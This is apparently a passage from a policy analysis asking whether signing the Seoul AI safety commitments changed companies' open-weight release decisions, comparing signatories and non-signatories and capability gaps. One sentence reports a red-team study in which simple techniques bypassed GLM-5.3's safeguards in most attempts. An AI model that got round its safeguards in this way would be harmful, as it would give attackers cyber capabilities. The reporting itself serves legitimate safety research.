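Signing is a poor predictor of whether a company publishes its weights. Two signatories, MiniMax and Cohere, released open models on 12 and 17 February 2026, and two companies that did not sign, Alibaba and Ant Group, did so on the 15th and 16th (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). Alibaba has also kept several of its strongest models closed, as has Meta, which signed.

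Alibaba released its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, as a hosted service on 16 November 2026. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that the company would publish smaller versions soon. Keeping the best model and giving away weaker ones is a common commercial strategy, and Alibaba had been trying to earn more from its models. In August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan for Alibaba to take a share of the revenue that large companies earned from its next open-weight model. Alibaba therefore most likely kept the weights closed to make more money, although it is not known to have given a reason.

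Alibaba also made safety changes to Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company removed training data that would have made the model better at cyberattacks, kept data useful for defence, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a signatory had announced these changes, an observer might well have credited them to the Seoul commitments.

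Baidu, another Chinese company that did not sign, moved from closed models to open ones. In 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, argued that closed models were better and had a sounder business model. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Baidu announced that it would open its Ernie models, and it published Ernie 4.5 that June. Competition seems to have changed its policy.

Moonshot AI usually publishes the weights of its best model soon after launch. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that the company unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and had released the weights by 27 July. Before the release, Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed a countdown to that date and mentioned no safety condition. The company also began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according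 to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a deadline it met.

Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish its model's weights. Three days after launching Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines, so it could spread further than Moonshot's computers allowed. A company with plenty of computing power and a large sales force, such as Google, gains much less from this.

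Companies that didn't sign have also delayed models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after trouble training it on Huawei's chips. If a signatory had delayed a model for as long without explanation, outsiders could easily have suspected that a safety threshold was the reason.

### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, but the gap is not necessarily a sign of restraint. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the Chinese and American leaders were about three months apart.

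Amazon signed the Seoul commitments and Moonshot did not, so this three-month difference is roughly what one would expect if signing restrained companies. But Amazon published Ergo, and is not known to have withheld a stronger open model because of a threshold. The American companies with the strongest models mostly sell access to them, and have done so since before Seoul.

The pattern also changes with the subject. In cybersecurity, the best open model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu.ai, which had signed the commitments. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that it was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu.ai, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the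 model's safeguards in at least 64% of attempts.

Different methods also give different gaps. Raschka puts the gap at 71 days when Llama 3.1 405B was released. Counting back from that release gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis averaged four tests and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a lag of seven months. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

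The trend also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. If companies were becoming more careful about dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity would be one of the first places to look for a widening gap.

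Even a reliable measure of the gap would be weak evidence of restraint, since a developer may be behind because it has fewer chips, less money or worse data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability. The gap can also grow as time passes, without any company changing its behaviour. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it and 93 days behind 29 days later. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so public release dates don't show who is holding what back.

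A more useful measure would be the gap between a company's best model and the best one it publishes. For Moonshot, that gap lasted 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, if the company had nothing better in private. Meta, which signed the commitments, and Alibaba, which did not, both kept stronger models closed, so this measure groups a signatory with a non-signatory. The gap reflects a company's choice about what to release, but it doesn't show whether the company was being cautious or wanted to charge for access.

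### China's own safety commitments

Some companies that didn't sign in Seoul made promises elsewhere. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. It is unclear whether Moonshot signed.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the Chinese text has similar and sometimes identical language to the Seoul text on testing for severe threats and on transparency, and thinks that the Seoul text directly inspired it. The companies that signed the Chinese text promised to assess models before making them public. Unlike the Seoul text, it has a specific line on safety measures for open-source projects, but it does not focus on red lines or on what a company will do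 if a model crosses one. Singer suggests that China may have seen red lines as too restrictive while it was trying to encourage the industry.

The alliance's signatories therefore promised to test but not to stop. Both they and the Seoul signatories had agreed to look for risks, so comparing the two groups can at best show the effect of adding thresholds. If the Seoul text also shaped the Chinese one, the summit may have influenced companies that never signed there, and the comparison would understate the summit's effect.

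A revised version in July 2025 asked companies to do more to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The company could have changed a release because of those tests without outsiders knowing, just as a signatory could.

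Singer writes that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and that their absence need not mean a lack of interest. Politics may have kept some away. If so, whether a company signed is weaker evidence of its attitude to safety than it appears, at least in China.

The Chinese government may also affect what companies publish. In July 2026, officials talked to companies including Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu.ai) about limiting overseas access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed four months later, which would be consistent with such pressure. But Moonshot published its best models in both July and November. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observed in August that open releases had continued and that Beijing had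 not decided how to balance openness with control.

Signers and non-signers differ in other ways that affect releases. Most large American developers signed, while most large Chinese ones did not. American companies generally have more computing power and more paying customers for closed models. Chinese companies can use open weights to win users abroad who might hesitate to send their data to a server in China. The Chinese companies MiniMax, 01.ai and Zhipu.ai did sign. MiniMax and Zhipu.ai release weights much as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, which suggests that country and business model matter more than the signature. However, neither has published a framework, so their releases don't show what happens when a Chinese company keeps the whole commitment.

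### Whether the expected pattern appears

Economists often estimate the effect of a policy by comparing how two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Let S be the share of signatories' planned open-weight releases that they withheld, delayed or altered for safety, and N the same share for companies that did not sign. The estimated effect of signing is

effect = (S after − S before) − (N after − N before)

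Subtracting the change in N removes influences that affected everyone, such as models becoming more dangerous. The method assumes that without the Seoul commitments the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

That assumption is doubtful, and nobody outside the companies can calculate the four shares, because companies keep most planned releases secret. Evidence from before Seoul is especially limited for non-signatories. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, so they had little more than a year to withhold anything before Seoul.

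A rough count from the release table shows that the evidence can easily mislead. The table lists 25 models, 13 of them from signatories. Companies cited safety as at least part of their reason for withholding, delaying or altering four releases: gpt-oss, Muse Spark, Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open. All four come from signatories. If signing were irrelevant and the four cases had fallen at random among the 25 models, the chance of all four coming from signatories would be about 6%, which looks like fair evidence of a difference between the groups.

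But three of the four decisions were Meta's, and one company's decisions are not independent. Counted by company, two of the eight signatories in the table gave such a reason, and none of the four other companies did. If two of the twelve companies were picked at random, the chance that both would be signatories is about 42%. If Alibaba's safety changes to Qwen4-Max also count, the share is one in four in both groups. The table is also not a random sample, so these figures only illustrate how little a few cases can establish.

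The comparison over time gives weaker evidence that signing had an effect. OpenAI and Meta, the two signatories with safety-related cases after Seoul, are also the two with cases before it. A selection effect would produce this pattern, with companies already inclined to hold back some models signing a promise to do so. Signatories with no earlier cases, such as Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, are not known to have started holding back models for safety reasons.

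Meta's explanations did change. In 2023 it said it had run out of time to test a model, but it stated no standard for passing. By 2026 it was rating models against written risk levels and publishing conditions for an open release. This change is the most consistent with an effect of signing, although by 2026 California law also required a framework.
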